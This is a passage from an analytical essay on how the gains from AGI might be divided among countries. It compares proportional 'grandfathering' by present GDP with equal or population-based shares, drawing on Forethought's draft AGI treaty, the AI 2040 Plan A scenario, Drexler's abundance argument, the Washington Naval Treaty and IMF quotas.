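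Equity in the project also covers only some of the gains. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to its AI systems, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The draft treaty also promises them a "fair share of newly-valuable resources" but doesn't define "fair". If AI makes minerals on the seabed or in space worth exploiting, how that word is interpreted could matter more to India than its 0.94%.

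The voting rules, as Forethought summarizes them, limit the United States' power. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, require two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members (six of nine). The consent requirement is the stronger safeguard, because the United States can reach the vote threshold more easily than its 52% of the votes suggests.

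Companies and individuals can buy equity but get no votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, so non-members with reserved equity apparently get no votes either. Before anyone buys into the 23%, the founders hold all the votes, and the United States has 52 out of 67, or 78%. Its share stays above two thirds until other countries have bought 11 of the 23 points. The draft treaty's voting clause requires only two thirds of the vote and does not mention the founders' consent, so under that text the United States could at first take even major decisions alone.

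The other founders would keep some physical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be on their territory, all founders would have access to kill switches, and each would hold part of the encrypted model. Forethought intends the treaty to be interim, with members replacing it within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But amendments count as major decisions. Even if other countries bought the whole 23%, they and the other founders would hold only 38 of 90 votes, so the United States could block any amendment that reduced its share.

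### Equal claims that people may sell

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, divides different gains by different rules. For household income, it uses a nearly equal split. Once AI can do most white-collar work, voters introduce a citizen's dividend that rises with the production of computing power. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, puts the dividend at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

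The scenario is less equal between countries. The United States and China design the rules together, and other governments agree to follow them in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it generates. *Introducing Plan A* calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI on its own. If that is right, a smaller country's share depends mostly on the generosity of the US and Chinese governments.

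Present holdings matter directly once the governments agree to let their robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. If each country could quadruple its own stock, this would be exactly the proportional rule. Equal growth has a military rationale that doesn't depend on anyone deserving it. *Introducing Plan A* points out that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and an equally large Chinese one by 100%, America's would be nine times as big after ten years, and America could easily crush its rival.

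But the two governments would still have to agree on the starting numbers. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per head would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to basing the caps on what each country has when it signs. The reviewer sees no natural compromise. The positions would probably be reversed for AI chips, where the United States leads. The United States could end up defending current holdings as the baseline for chips while rejecting them for robots.

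The scenario gives the United States a cap of 80 million robots in 2032, when a permit for one robot costs around $200,000, so all the American permits together are worth about $16 trillion. If regulators gave them to existing users for free, as they usually have with fishing quotas, companies that bought robots early would receive that wealth on top of whatever the robots earned.

The largest gains come after 2040, when superintelligent AI makes it possible to settle other star systems. The team put this material in an epilogue and a supplement on space because, according to *Introducing Plan A*, they worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions for galaxies too strange. In the epilogue, everyone receives tickets to space, and one reader discussing *AI 2040 Plan A* estimates each person's share at about a ten-billionth of everything humanity could ever reach.

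At this stage, a billionaire's claim is no larger than a farm labourer's. Owners may then sell their claims for assets on Earth, so wealth from before AGI shapes the final holdings. The essay *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to the lasting underclass this could create, and stresses that the wealthy end up in control because the scenario's designers chose to make the claims tradable. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors says that the team wanted to sketch a concrete solution, but that in practice people should mostly leave such problems to AIs with good enough philosophical judgement.

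How far ticket sales would undo the equal start depends on what space is worth compared with wealth on Earth. Suppose A holds 80 and B holds 20 in earthly assets, and each gets half the tickets. B has little interest in space and will sell at the going price.

If all the tickets together are worth 10, A can buy B's half for 5. A then owns all of space and still has 75 on Earth, while B has only 25 on Earth. This divides space far more unequally than the proportional rule, which splits it 4 to 1. If the tickets are worth 1,000, B's half costs 500, which A can't afford. If A spends all of its 80, its share of space rises only from 50% to 58%, and B ends up with 42% of space and everything on Earth.

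The reader who estimated the size of the claims expects that buying them would be expensive. Even people who care only mildly about their share of the universe would want a good price, and there may not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

This looks right for today's economy. If half of the world's 8.2 billion people asked $1 million each, buying them out would cost $4,100 trillion, about 35 years of present world output. But in the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. The same purchase would then cost about two months of output, and the owners of the new industries might well be able to pay it. Asking prices would also rise, because someone who receives $1.6 million a year from the citizen's dividend has little reason to give up a galaxy for $1 million.

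The date sales begin could matter as much as the equal handout, because people are likely to accept low prices if they can sell before the dividend has made them rich and before anyone knows how a distant star system could be used. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the supplement considers a waiting period before sale but calls even that somewhat paternalistic.

The team also suggests releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. This would reduce the influence of current wealth on the later rounds, as long as nobody could sign away a future claim in advance. The epilogue also suggests reserving 10% for people who behaved altruistically. Wealth wouldn't directly affect who received that share, although rich people can more easily afford conspicuous generosity.

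A buyer of galaxies also needs assurance that settlers already living nearby won't take them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) quotes the supplement's suggestion to put a superintelligent AI on every probe that leaves for another star, to stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought adds that the same AI could enforce contracts between star systems when the parties ask for it. Under those arrangements, someone who sold a claim too cheaply in 2041 could not send a ship to take it back.

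## Why existing powers might accept the rule

Forethought would give the United States 52% of its AGI project because it thinks the US government would otherwise have too little reason to join. Similar reasoning supports grandfathering in general. It runs in four steps:

1. A deal on sharing the gains needs the consent of every party that could block it.
2. Those parties will consent only if they expect to do at least as well as in the no-deal outcome.
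3. Dividing the gains by present holdings meets that condition.
4. More equal divisions either fail to meet it or would take too long to negotiate.

Scholars of climate treaties have argued over the first two steps for years. Posner and Weisbach (2013), in *International Paretianism*, hold that no state should be worse off for joining a treaty, since states join only when they expect to gain. They accept that this principle rules out nearly all the major proposals, and they urge their colleagues to stop trying to use climate treaties to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth. Lefkowitz (2023), in *Political Feasibility and a Global Climate Treaty*, defends the same principle by arguing that people have extremely limited altruism towards foreigners.

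The climate principle only rules out losses, so it doesn't determine how A and B should split their gain of 900. The last two steps have to determine that, and both depend on what the parties would get without a deal.

### Who can block a deal

The United States and China could each ruin an agreement by building AGI outside it. Some other countries could delay one because they control something the leaders need. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* gives the example of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for advanced AI chips. China needs those chips, but Nvidia relies on critical minerals whose supply China dominates, and both governments use export controls to exploit the other's dependence. The essay predicts that some countries will gain little from AI overall but keep leverage because they dominate one key input. The Netherlands is an obvious candidate,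 as the home of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

Legislatures and companies can block a deal too. The United States can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present vote for it, and an AI company that expects to dominate its market has good reason to lobby against sharing the proceeds.

The power to block an agreement doesn't track GDP. If shares had to reflect that power, the Netherlands could claim far more than its share of world output because of its hold on chip production, while India, which has a much larger economy but no comparable hold, might have to settle for less. Most poor countries couldn't block anything. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, two in three people already use AI tools in some high-income countries, but only about 5% do in many low-income ones. An agreement that had to satisfy only the parties able to block it could leave poor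 countries out altogether. Grandfathering would treat them better, because their income would grow at the same rate as everyone else's, but the need for consent doesn't explain why they should get even this much.

### What an AI leader expects without a deal

The proportional rule suits a country that expects its share of the world economy to stay about the same, but the US government hopes its share will grow. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes how industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world during the Industrial Revolution, and asks whether AI will cause a second divergence. It leaves the question open, but describes the administration's policy as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance".

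Even in modest forecasts, the United States gains more than its present share. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper, estimates how much AI will raise each region's output over ten years. It takes an estimate of AI's effect on productivity in one country and scales it for the others by exposure (the share of workers in jobs that AI is likely to affect) and preparedness (an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation).

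In the high-growth case, output rises by 5.4% in the United States, 4.4% in the European Union and Switzerland, 3.5% in China, 2.7% in low-income countries and nearly 4% worldwide. The low-growth figures are about a third as large. China's figure may be too low because the method counts exposed workers, and China's factories could gain a good deal from AI in robots and machines.

Under the proportional rule, every economy would grow by about 4%. Low-income countries would gain nearly 50% more than they would on their own, and the United States would give up about a quarter of its gain. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* puts American GDP at $31.8 trillion, so this would cost the country roughly $450 billion a year. In this case, the rule would transfer money from the richest large economy to poorer ones, even though it looks like a concession to the rich.

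The cost could be even higher. Cerutti and colleagues assume that every country has full access to AI. When they instead halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China, to represent restrictions on chips and data, AI's effect on American growth is more than three times its effect in low-income countries. The paper also models generative AI as economists saw it in early 2025, a much smaller change than AGI.

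Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers the larger change. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. (A quarter can't literally rise eightfold. But if American output grew eight times as much as everyone else's, the country's share would come to a little over 70%.)

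If world output grows tenfold with or without a deal, from 100 to 1,000, the United States would go from 26 to 260 under the proportional rule and to 700 in Forethought's scenario. A US government that was sure of that scenario would give up 440 by signing. If it cared only about money, it would sign only if the deal made the world about 2.7 times richer than it would be without one.

Forethought calls its essay speculative and gives several reasons why an American lead might stay smaller. Even if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, countries that trade with one another grow together, so the rest of the world, with 75% of the economy, could outgrow the United States by trading among themselves. To pull away, the United States would first need more than half of world output. It would also need foreign suppliers, and Forethought imagines a sudden break in trade temporarily cutting output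 everywhere to a third of its previous level.

Forethought is least sure about how fast technology would spread. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. A superintelligent American system might direct workers in a German factory to build robots, and if several AI companies bid for that work, the factory's owners could keep most of the profit. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

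Adoption rates are another reason for doubt. A Council on Foreign Relations essay argues that the countries building the best AI models won't necessarily gain the most from them. It cites a Microsoft estimate that ranks the United States 24th in the share of people using generative AI, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

At the other extreme, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two competing economies, one of which reaches AGI 3 to 24 months before the other. The follower can catch up by copying, while the leader can stay ahead by using AI to improve AI, learning from wider use, or spending its extra income on more hardware. Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different assumptions about the strength of each effect. The gap closed in 20–24% of runs, and the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income after 20 years in 39–62%,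 depending on the head start and how quickly investment responds.

Those percentages depend on how widely Sytsma set the ranges for quantities that nobody has measured, so they are not forecasts. But they show how far apart the possible no-deal outcomes are. If two economies start out equal and one ends up 100 times as rich, it has 99% of their combined income, whereas the proportional rule would have given it 50%.

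The same uncertainty could make a deal easier to reach early. A government that doesn't know whether it will end up with 99% or 1% has a reason to insure itself, but that reason disappears once it knows it has won. Sytsma also finds that a follower gets much better results by acting while the gap is small, so its bargaining power probably shrinks over time.

### When both sides expect to win

A rising power has its own reason to refuse the rule, because dividing gains by present holdings would fix its share at a level it expects to outgrow. Statistics Times (2026), using IMF data, puts the American economy $11.2 trillion ahead of China's at market exchange rates, but that lead is shrinking. At purchasing power parity, China is already ahead by 11.7 trillion international dollars, and its lead is growing. Springboard India's *World Economic Outlook, 2026* reports an IMF projection that India,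 now the sixth-largest economy at market rates, will be third by 2031. India would have little reason to accept a rule based on its 2026 position. Japan was in a similar position between the world wars, when it accepted a fixed ratio of warships and later rejected it.

The United States and China can each point to evidence that it will win the AI race. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly twelve times China's. But Chinese organisations employ 37% of the world's top AI researchers, compared with 32% for American ones, and China generates twice as much electricity as the United States.

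If both sides are optimistic, their expectations can add up to more than there will be to share. Suppose A now has 80, B has 20, and the future total will be 1,000. Without a deal, A expects to end up with 930 and B expects 300, which adds up to 1,230. The proportional rule gives them 800 and 200, so both refuse. At least one of them would also refuse any other division of the 1,000.

A deal can still succeed if it makes the total larger, for example by preventing a war or an AI accident. With a total of 1,300, A and B could each take what they expected without a deal and split the remaining 70, ending with 965 and 335. The proportional rule would give B only 260, so B would still refuse. The total would have to reach 1,500 for B's fifth to equal the 300 it expected without a deal. To get everyone to sign, it is better to start from what each party would get without a deal than from what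 each has now.

Present holdings have the practical advantage of giving negotiators a published figure, such as GDP, to start from. Governments have no such figure for what another government would gain from refusing, and each would exaggerate its own gain. This advantage is limited, since the American share could be 15% or 75% depending on which published figure the negotiators choose.

Some governments may also refuse a profitable deal because they consider it unjust. Lefkowitz discusses this objection for climate treaties, where critics say that poor states will reject a treaty requiring them to pay rich ones to cut emissions. A poor country offered a 1,000-fold rise in income would probably accept even if it thought the formula unjust, but a great power might refuse a deal that put it permanently in second place.

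Sharing the gains could slow a race. Dennis and Manning point out that sharing reduces what a country loses by coming second. A lagging state that trusted the leader to share might do better to cut its own AI spending and collect its share than to gamble on winning. They warn that sharing the technology could instead speed up the race, because it might bring the laggard close enough to try to win. Sharing money largely avoids that problem.

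But the leader has to keep paying after it has won, when it least needs anyone's consent. Dennis and Manning note that leading states could go back on their commitments, which would leave countries that had planned on the benefits more vulnerable than before. The proportional rule is especially exposed to this because the transfers it requires could be very large. If the United States ended up producing 70% of world output and had agreed to keep 26%, it would have to hand over more than three fifths of its output every year. Dennis and Manning suggest that a dominant United States might still share something with its rivals, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. That motive gives it no reason to restore the ratios of 2026.

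Forethought suggests one reason the leading countries might hold back. Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them can outgrow the other 49 by trading among themselves, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that prevents any group from outgrowing the rest. Forethought finds this interesting but not decisive, since a shared ideology or an AI-enforced promise could hold the winning group together. A single country that outgrew the world wouldn't face this problem, because its government could stop part of it from breaking away.

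### Drexler's argument from abundance

In his 2018 talk and a 2024 essay with the same title, Drexler questions the assumption made so far that a larger share is worth fighting for, arguing that it becomes less true the more there is to divide.

Suppose two rivals each hold half of the world's resources, and each values every doubling of its own resources equally. If the total grows by 50%, a rival that keeps half ends with 1.5 times what it had, while one that seizes 90% ends with 2.7 times. Those are gains of about 0.6 and 1.4 doublings, so sharing equally provides only 41% of the benefit of grabbing. If the total grows a thousandfold, the rival that shares ends with 1,000 times what it had, while the one that grabs ends with 1,800 times. Those are gains of about 10 and 10.8 doublings, so sharing equally provides 92% of the benefit of grabbing.

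These percentages matter because grabbing can fail. If a failed grab leaves a rival with what it has today, the attempt is worth making at 50% growth if its chance of success is above 41%, but at thousandfold growth only if it is above 92%. The rival could also lose far more than the gains, since the other side might fight back. Drexler concludes in the talk that trying to take everything has a negative value once risk is included, and that each party does best by aiming for an outcome the others consider reasonably fair.

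He wants policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires could all accept, and that would also make the rural poor well off. As part of this search, he claims that AI could end poverty while preserving relative wealth, which is possible if growth is large enough. If all incomes and fortunes grew a thousandfold, someone who lives on $2 a day would have $2,000 a day, and billionaires would still be as far ahead in relative terms.

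The choice of rule matters much more when there is less growth. World output is about $41 per person per day. If it grows by 50%, the proportional rule gives a person on $2 a day another dollar, while splitting the gains equally among everyone on Earth gives them about $21 more. World output would have to grow more than elevenfold before the proportional rule left that person as well off as the equal split does. Preserving relative wealth can therefore still end poverty, but only once the world is much richer.

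When Drexler gave the talk, he thought that growth on this scale lay outside what serious policymakers could discuss, and he proposed that unofficial groups draft agreements in advance. Governments would then have something ready to adopt once AI made the old assumptions look absurd. This affects what "feasible" means in the practical argument. *Pareto Improvements and Feasible Climate Solutions*, a book chapter, questions what supporters of the no-state-worse-off principle mean by feasibility in climate policy, and argues that a different understanding would admit a wider range of solutions. The same could be true of AI, since a division that no government would sign today might become acceptable once officials expected a thousandfold expansion.

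The essay acknowledges in a note that the logarithmic assumption doesn't itself make the fight over shares less intense. The difference between a 50% share and a 90% share is about 0.85 doublings whether the total has grown by 50% or a thousandfold. Someone who values every doubling equally would want to go from $100 million a year to $200 million as much as from $100,000 to $200,000. Drexler thinks most people would care far more about doubling what they have now than about doubling an enormous windfall. That is plausible, but it is a separate assumption about psychology.

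He also says the parties need to decide on the whole expansion at once. If output grows by 50% a year, it takes about 17 years to grow a thousandfold. Governments that renegotiated shares every year would face roughly the 50% case each time, with strong reasons to grab a larger share. His argument therefore works best for a deal that the parties sign before the growth starts and can't easily reopen.

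### What an equal division would cost the United States

Anyone who accepts Drexler's reasoning can apply it to equal shares. The United States has about 26% of world output and 4.2% of the world's people. Suppose every country keeps what it has and governments divide only the gains, either by present output (the proportional rule) or by population. The last column below shows what the United States gains under division by population as a percentage of what it gains under the proportional rule, both measured in doublings.

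| World output grows to | US output under the proportional rule | US output if population decides | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 1.5 times | 1.08 times | 19% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 2.5 times | 39% |
| 100 times | 100 times | 17 times | 62% |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 162 times | 74% |

In the bottom row, world output rises from 1 to 1,000, a gain of 999. The United States has 4.2% of the world's population, so dividing the gain by population gives it about 42. Added to the 0.26 it already has, that makes 42.2, a 162-fold rise. This is about 7.3 doublings, compared with about 10 for the 1,000-fold rise under the proportional rule, so the United States gets 74% of the logarithmic gain. American output per person, now about $92,000 a year, would reach about $15 million if the gain were divided by population and $92 million under the proportional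 rule.

If the world economy grows by 50%, a US government has a strong reason to insist on its present share, because an equal division of the gains would make the country only 8% richer. With thousandfold growth, it should prefer the equal division to any gamble with less than a 74% chance of the proportional rule and nothing otherwise.

This argument holds up fairly well even if the United States expects to dominate. Suppose that without a deal it might capture 70% of a world economy that has grown a thousandfold, or might fail and stay where it is today. On the logarithmic assumption, it should accept a division by population if it puts its chance of success below about 64%, and the proportional rule, which pays it more, if it puts that chance below about 87%. A government with serious doubts about winning the race, or about surviving it, should therefore be willing to sign either.

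The qualification in Drexler's note applies here too. In absolute terms, the equal division leaves the United States about half a doubling poorer at 50% growth and about 2.6 doublings poorer at thousandfold growth. This loss looks small only in comparison with the whole gain, or to people who care less about each further doubling once they are very rich. Drexler's argument that rivals should stop fighting over shares relies on the same comparison. If abundance makes the United States more willing to accept half instead of 90%, it should also make it more willing to accept an equal division. Abundance makes it easier to agree on almost any division that gives everyone a substantial amount, so it does not by itself favour grandfathering.

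It is also unclear whether an equal division would take longer to negotiate. Governments can look up population as easily as GDP, and they don't have to choose an exchange rate. They would still have to decide whether to divide equally among people or among states. But Bostrom doubts that present powers would accept a more inclusive project run by the United Nations, and much of the difficulty is their reluctance to give up what they have. They would have less reason to spend time resisting if they lost less by sharing.

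### Rivals and relative power

Governments care about how large their economies are relative to others, as well as how much their citizens can buy. At market exchange rates, China's economy is a little under two thirds the size of America's, and the proportional rule would preserve that ratio. If governments instead divided a thousandfold expansion by population, Americans would be 162 times richer. But China's and India's economies would each end up about four times as large as America's, which might make Americans feel less safe.

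Drexler recognises this limit to his argument. He thinks great abundance would ease competition for status to some degree, because people can put up with large differences in wealth when everyone lives well, but he says the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He suggests that AI could make possible military systems that are good for defence and useless for attack, so that one country's wealth needn't threaten another, though he says this needs further study. If he is right, the United States could accept a larger China, but if he is wrong, China has just as much reason to fear a permanently larger United States, and the proportional rule would reassure only the United States.

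Relative power is the best practical reason for keeping present ratios, but it applies only between countries that could threaten each other. The United States has no military reason to stay far richer than Malawi. Suppose the world economy grew a thousandfold and sub-Saharan Africa received 14.9% of the gains, equal to its share of world population, instead of 1.7%, its share of world GDP. If everyone else divided the rest in proportion to present output, the United States and China would each become about 866 times richer instead of 1,000 times, and the ratio between them would not change.

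## What happened when institutions divided shares by existing strength

Rivals that worry about relative power have sometimes tried to preserve the existing balance between them. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building battleships and keep their fleets at roughly the existing ratio. Later, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) based its members' votes largely on economic size, and Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which Forethought modelled its AGI project, based them on how much each member used its satellites. Japan eventually withdrew from the naval treaty and China is still waiting for a larger share of the IMF, but the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat without leaving.

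### Battleships at 5:5:3

Hughes started from existing strength because the fleets already afloat gave negotiators a number that didn't depend on what any country claimed to need. In the opening speech printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he argued that any country could find grounds for wanting a bigger navy, and that "what one may do another may demand the opportunity to rival".

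Dividing shares by existing strength still required choosing what to count. Hughes used the tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and counted unfinished ships in proportion to how complete they were. Counting unfinished ships probably helped the United States, which had a large building programme under way. In a State Department telegram to the American ambassador in Tokyo, Hughes wrote that Japan's fleet by this measure was closer to half the size of the American fleet than to three fifths, and that he had offered three fifths "to be very liberal".

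The Washington Naval Treaty, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each, although France was keeping about a fifth more tonnage than Italy at the time. The limits followed existing strength for the three largest navies but only loosely for France and Italy. Like a cap on pollution, the treaty divided a smaller total than governments had planned, so the parties were sharing cuts rather than gains.

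Japan's navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted a limit of 60% of American tonnage because he expected Japan to do worse without a treaty. Sadao Asada recounts this from Japanese naval records in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Kato had designed Japan's plan for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, but in 1919, with the country heading into a recession, he told a parliamentary committee that Japan was "simply not up to" a naval race with the United States. He thought avoiding war with America was the essence of national defence, and that a country's peacetime fleet should be no larger than its economy could support.

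Besides the ratio, he got an agreement that the United States, Britain and Japan would not build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. An American fleet sent against Japan would have to cross the ocean without well-equipped bases at the far end. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes accepted this because he believed Congress would never pay for such bases in peacetime, and the exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the American plan would have scrapped.

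American codebreakers read Japan's diplomatic cables during the conference. A U.S. Naval Institute history of the naval treaties reports that the cables confirmed what it would take to get Tokyo to accept 60%. So Hughes knew roughly how little Japan would settle for.

Kato's officers thought he had given away too much. Japanese planners had learned that the US Navy believed it needed at least a three-to-two advantage to mount an offensive across the Pacific. If Japan had 70% of the American tonnage, the American advantage would be about 1.43 to 1, just short of that threshold. At 60%, it would be about 1.67 to 1. The planners therefore believed that a fleet at 70% could deter an attack but one at 60% could not.

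Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, had two further objections. The United States could turn its enormous industry to building warships once a war began, so he thought a poorer country needed a larger fleet in peacetime to be equally safe. (A ratio of existing ships doesn't measure how fast each side can build more, and counting AI chips has the same problem.) He also thought honour was at stake, because a sovereign nation had a right to a navy as large as anyone's, so 70% was already a concession. On the day Japan accepted 60%, colleagues saw him in tears, shouting that for him the war with America started now.

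The cuts also hurt the careers of younger officers. The naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one. Asada notes that three of the young officers involved in the assassination of Japan's prime minister in May 1932 came from the classes most affected by the cuts.

Kato Tomosaburo became prime minister in 1922 and might have kept the navy supporting the treaty, but he died in August 1923. By then Kato Kanji was vice-chief of the Naval General Staff, and a new defence policy had named the United States as the main enemy and called a clash inevitable. That policy was written just as the treaty made it very difficult for either navy to attack across the Pacific.

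Navies could still compete in ships the treaty didn't limit, especially cruisers and submarines. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to extend the limits to them. In London in 1930, American and Japanese negotiators reached a compromise that gave Japan 69.75% of the American tonnage in these smaller warships overall, but only a little over 60% in heavy cruisers. The United States also promised to build its heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would have about 72% of the American strength in that class in 1935 before its share declined.

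Japan could therefore improve its position, but only with American and British consent, and the navy was not satisfied even when Japan won that consent. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, tried to appeal to the Emperor to block the treaty, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Prime Minister Hamaguchi forced the treaty through. Six weeks after he won final approval, a gunman shot him, and he died of the wound the following year.

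The Spectator (1921) reported Kato Tomosaburo as saying that Japan never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's. By 1934 his successors were claiming one. On 29 December that year, Japan gave formal notice that it would leave the treaty, which under its terms would then lapse at the end of 1936. The accompanying *Note Verbale* from Ambassador Saito described Japan's basic policy as "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan wanted to replace the ratios with a common upper limit for every major navy.

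The American delegate, Norman Davis, rejected Japan's demand for a common limit at the second London conference on 15 January 1936. In the statement he telegraphed to Washington, Davis pointed out that a common limit is itself a ratio of one to one. He argued that countries with long coastlines and scattered possessions need more ships to be equally safe, and that the existing ratios had given everyone as much security "as is humanly possible". He offered to cut all fleets by the same proportion, which would have kept Japan's ratio unchanged. The Japanese delegation withdrew that day.

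The record only partly supports the view that Japan had outgrown its 60%. Hughes's measure had put Japan's fleet nearer to 50%, and an unrestricted race against a much larger economy could have pushed the figure lower still. Kato Tomosaburo had signed because Japan couldn't outbuild the United States, which was as true in 1936 as in 1921. But different people were now making the decision. Japan had invaded Manchuria, left the League of Nations and narrowly avoided a military coup, and few politicians dared to oppose the admirals. Governments had cut warships to save money in the 1920s, but in the 1930s they ordered them to create jobs. A more generous ratio would not have removed any of these causes.

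The ratio still gave the treaty's opponents in Japan a simple grievance. Anyone could see that 3 is less than 5, but understanding the benefit of the Pacific bases clause required knowledge of naval strategy. The U.S. Naval Institute's history says that fleet ratios became measures of status as well as safety. Publishing AI shares by country would invite the same comparison every year.

### IMF quotas

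Each IMF member has a quota, which largely determines how much money it provides to the Fund, how much it can borrow and how many votes it has. The Fund's economists calculate what each quota would be under a formula that governments agreed in 2008:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Every variable is the member's share of the world total. GDP is a blend, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity. Openness is the sum of what a country receives from and pays to foreigners for goods, services and income. Variability measures how much its foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, which indicates how likely it is to need a loan. Reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency and similar assets. The exponent of 0.95, which the Fund calls compression, slightly reduces the shares of large members once the results are rescaled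 to add up to 100%.

The formula only guides negotiations, and governments set the actual quotas by agreement. The table compares those quotas with what GDP alone would contribute, using the 2025 GDP figures given earlier.

| | Actual quota share (%) | Share of blended GDP (%) | Points from GDP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4 | 21.5 | 10.8 |
| China | 6.4 | 17.7 | 8.9 |
| India | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

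GDP makes up half of the formula. That half alone would entitle China to more than its present quota and India to nearly all of its own. To justify its 17.4%, the United States would need to average over 13% of the world total on the remaining variables, and even more after compression, but it has only 9.9% of world exports and a small part of the world's reserves. With rough values for the missing terms, the formula gives the United States about 15%, China about 14%, and India between 3% and 4%.

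China's IMF quota is low mainly because the last realignment is old. Governments agreed on it in 2010, when China produced about 9% of world output at market exchange rates. It took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress had delayed approval for years. According to the IMF (2025), two members had still not consented to their own increases from that round.

In December 2023 the Fund's governors approved a further 50% increase in every member's quota. The IMF's announcement, as quoted by Context.ph, said the increase would be allocated to members "in proportion to their current quotas". This purely proportional rule would leave every member's share unchanged. Total quotas would rise from 476.4 billion to about 715 billion special drawing rights (SDR, the Fund's unit of account, worth a little more than a dollar). The American quota would grow by about 41 billion, China's by 15 billion and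 India's by 6.6 billion.

Members have to provide the money for the increase themselves, though, and the IMF planned to reduce its borrowing from governments at the same time, so its total lending capacity would stay about the same. Under the proportional rule, China loses mostly influence. If the governors had divided the new quotas by the formula, China would have received about 33 billion SDR instead of 15 billion, and its share would have risen from 6.4% to almost 9%.

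Giving every member the same percentage increase spared the governors from deciding whose share should shrink. Dividing the whole increase by the formula would have reduced many members' shares and moved China, whose quota is now just below Japan's, clearly into second place. Protecting the American veto doesn't explain the choice, because the United States would have kept its veto under the formula too. The most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so a member with more than 15% can block them, and the formula would have left the United States with about 16.6% of quotas and a slightly smaller share of votes.

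Even so, they have struggled to put it into effect. The increase needs the consent of members holding 85% of quotas, and the United States holds 17.4%, so the other members together hold only 82.6%. According to the IMF, members with 36.65% had consented by the end of October 2024. A year later the figure was 72.78%, from 132 members, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*. American consent would have taken the total past 85%, but the increase also depended on a separate condition about the Fund's credit lines.

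The Trump administration asked Congress for approval in its 2026 budget request. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* stresses that the plan leaves voting shares unchanged, so the United States would keep its veto and no country would gain power over another. In April 2026 the Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, told Reuters (2026) that she was optimistic Congress would act that year. The Fund then extended the deadline again, to 15 November (Yaregal, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, 2026). In mid-October the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Fund had sufficient resources and that the United States remained committed to a quota-based Fund (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026).

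Realignment has been even slower. When the governors approved the increase in 2023, they asked the Fund's Executive Board to develop options by June 2025 for shifting quota shares, possibly with a new formula. Any shift would need the same 85% majority, so the United States alone, or other members that stand to lose acting together, could block it.

China has stayed in the Fund despite all this, but it has also built institutions of its own. The most notable is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 and where China has about a quarter of the votes. A country with an outdated share can keep its seat while putting more of its effort elsewhere, and the incumbents may barely notice until the old institution matters less.

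### Intelsat

Intelsat's founders tied each member's share to its use of the satellites. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up the organisation in 1964 to own a worldwide communications system. Members supplied capital and paid for satellite time in exchange for service, a return on their investment and access to the technology.

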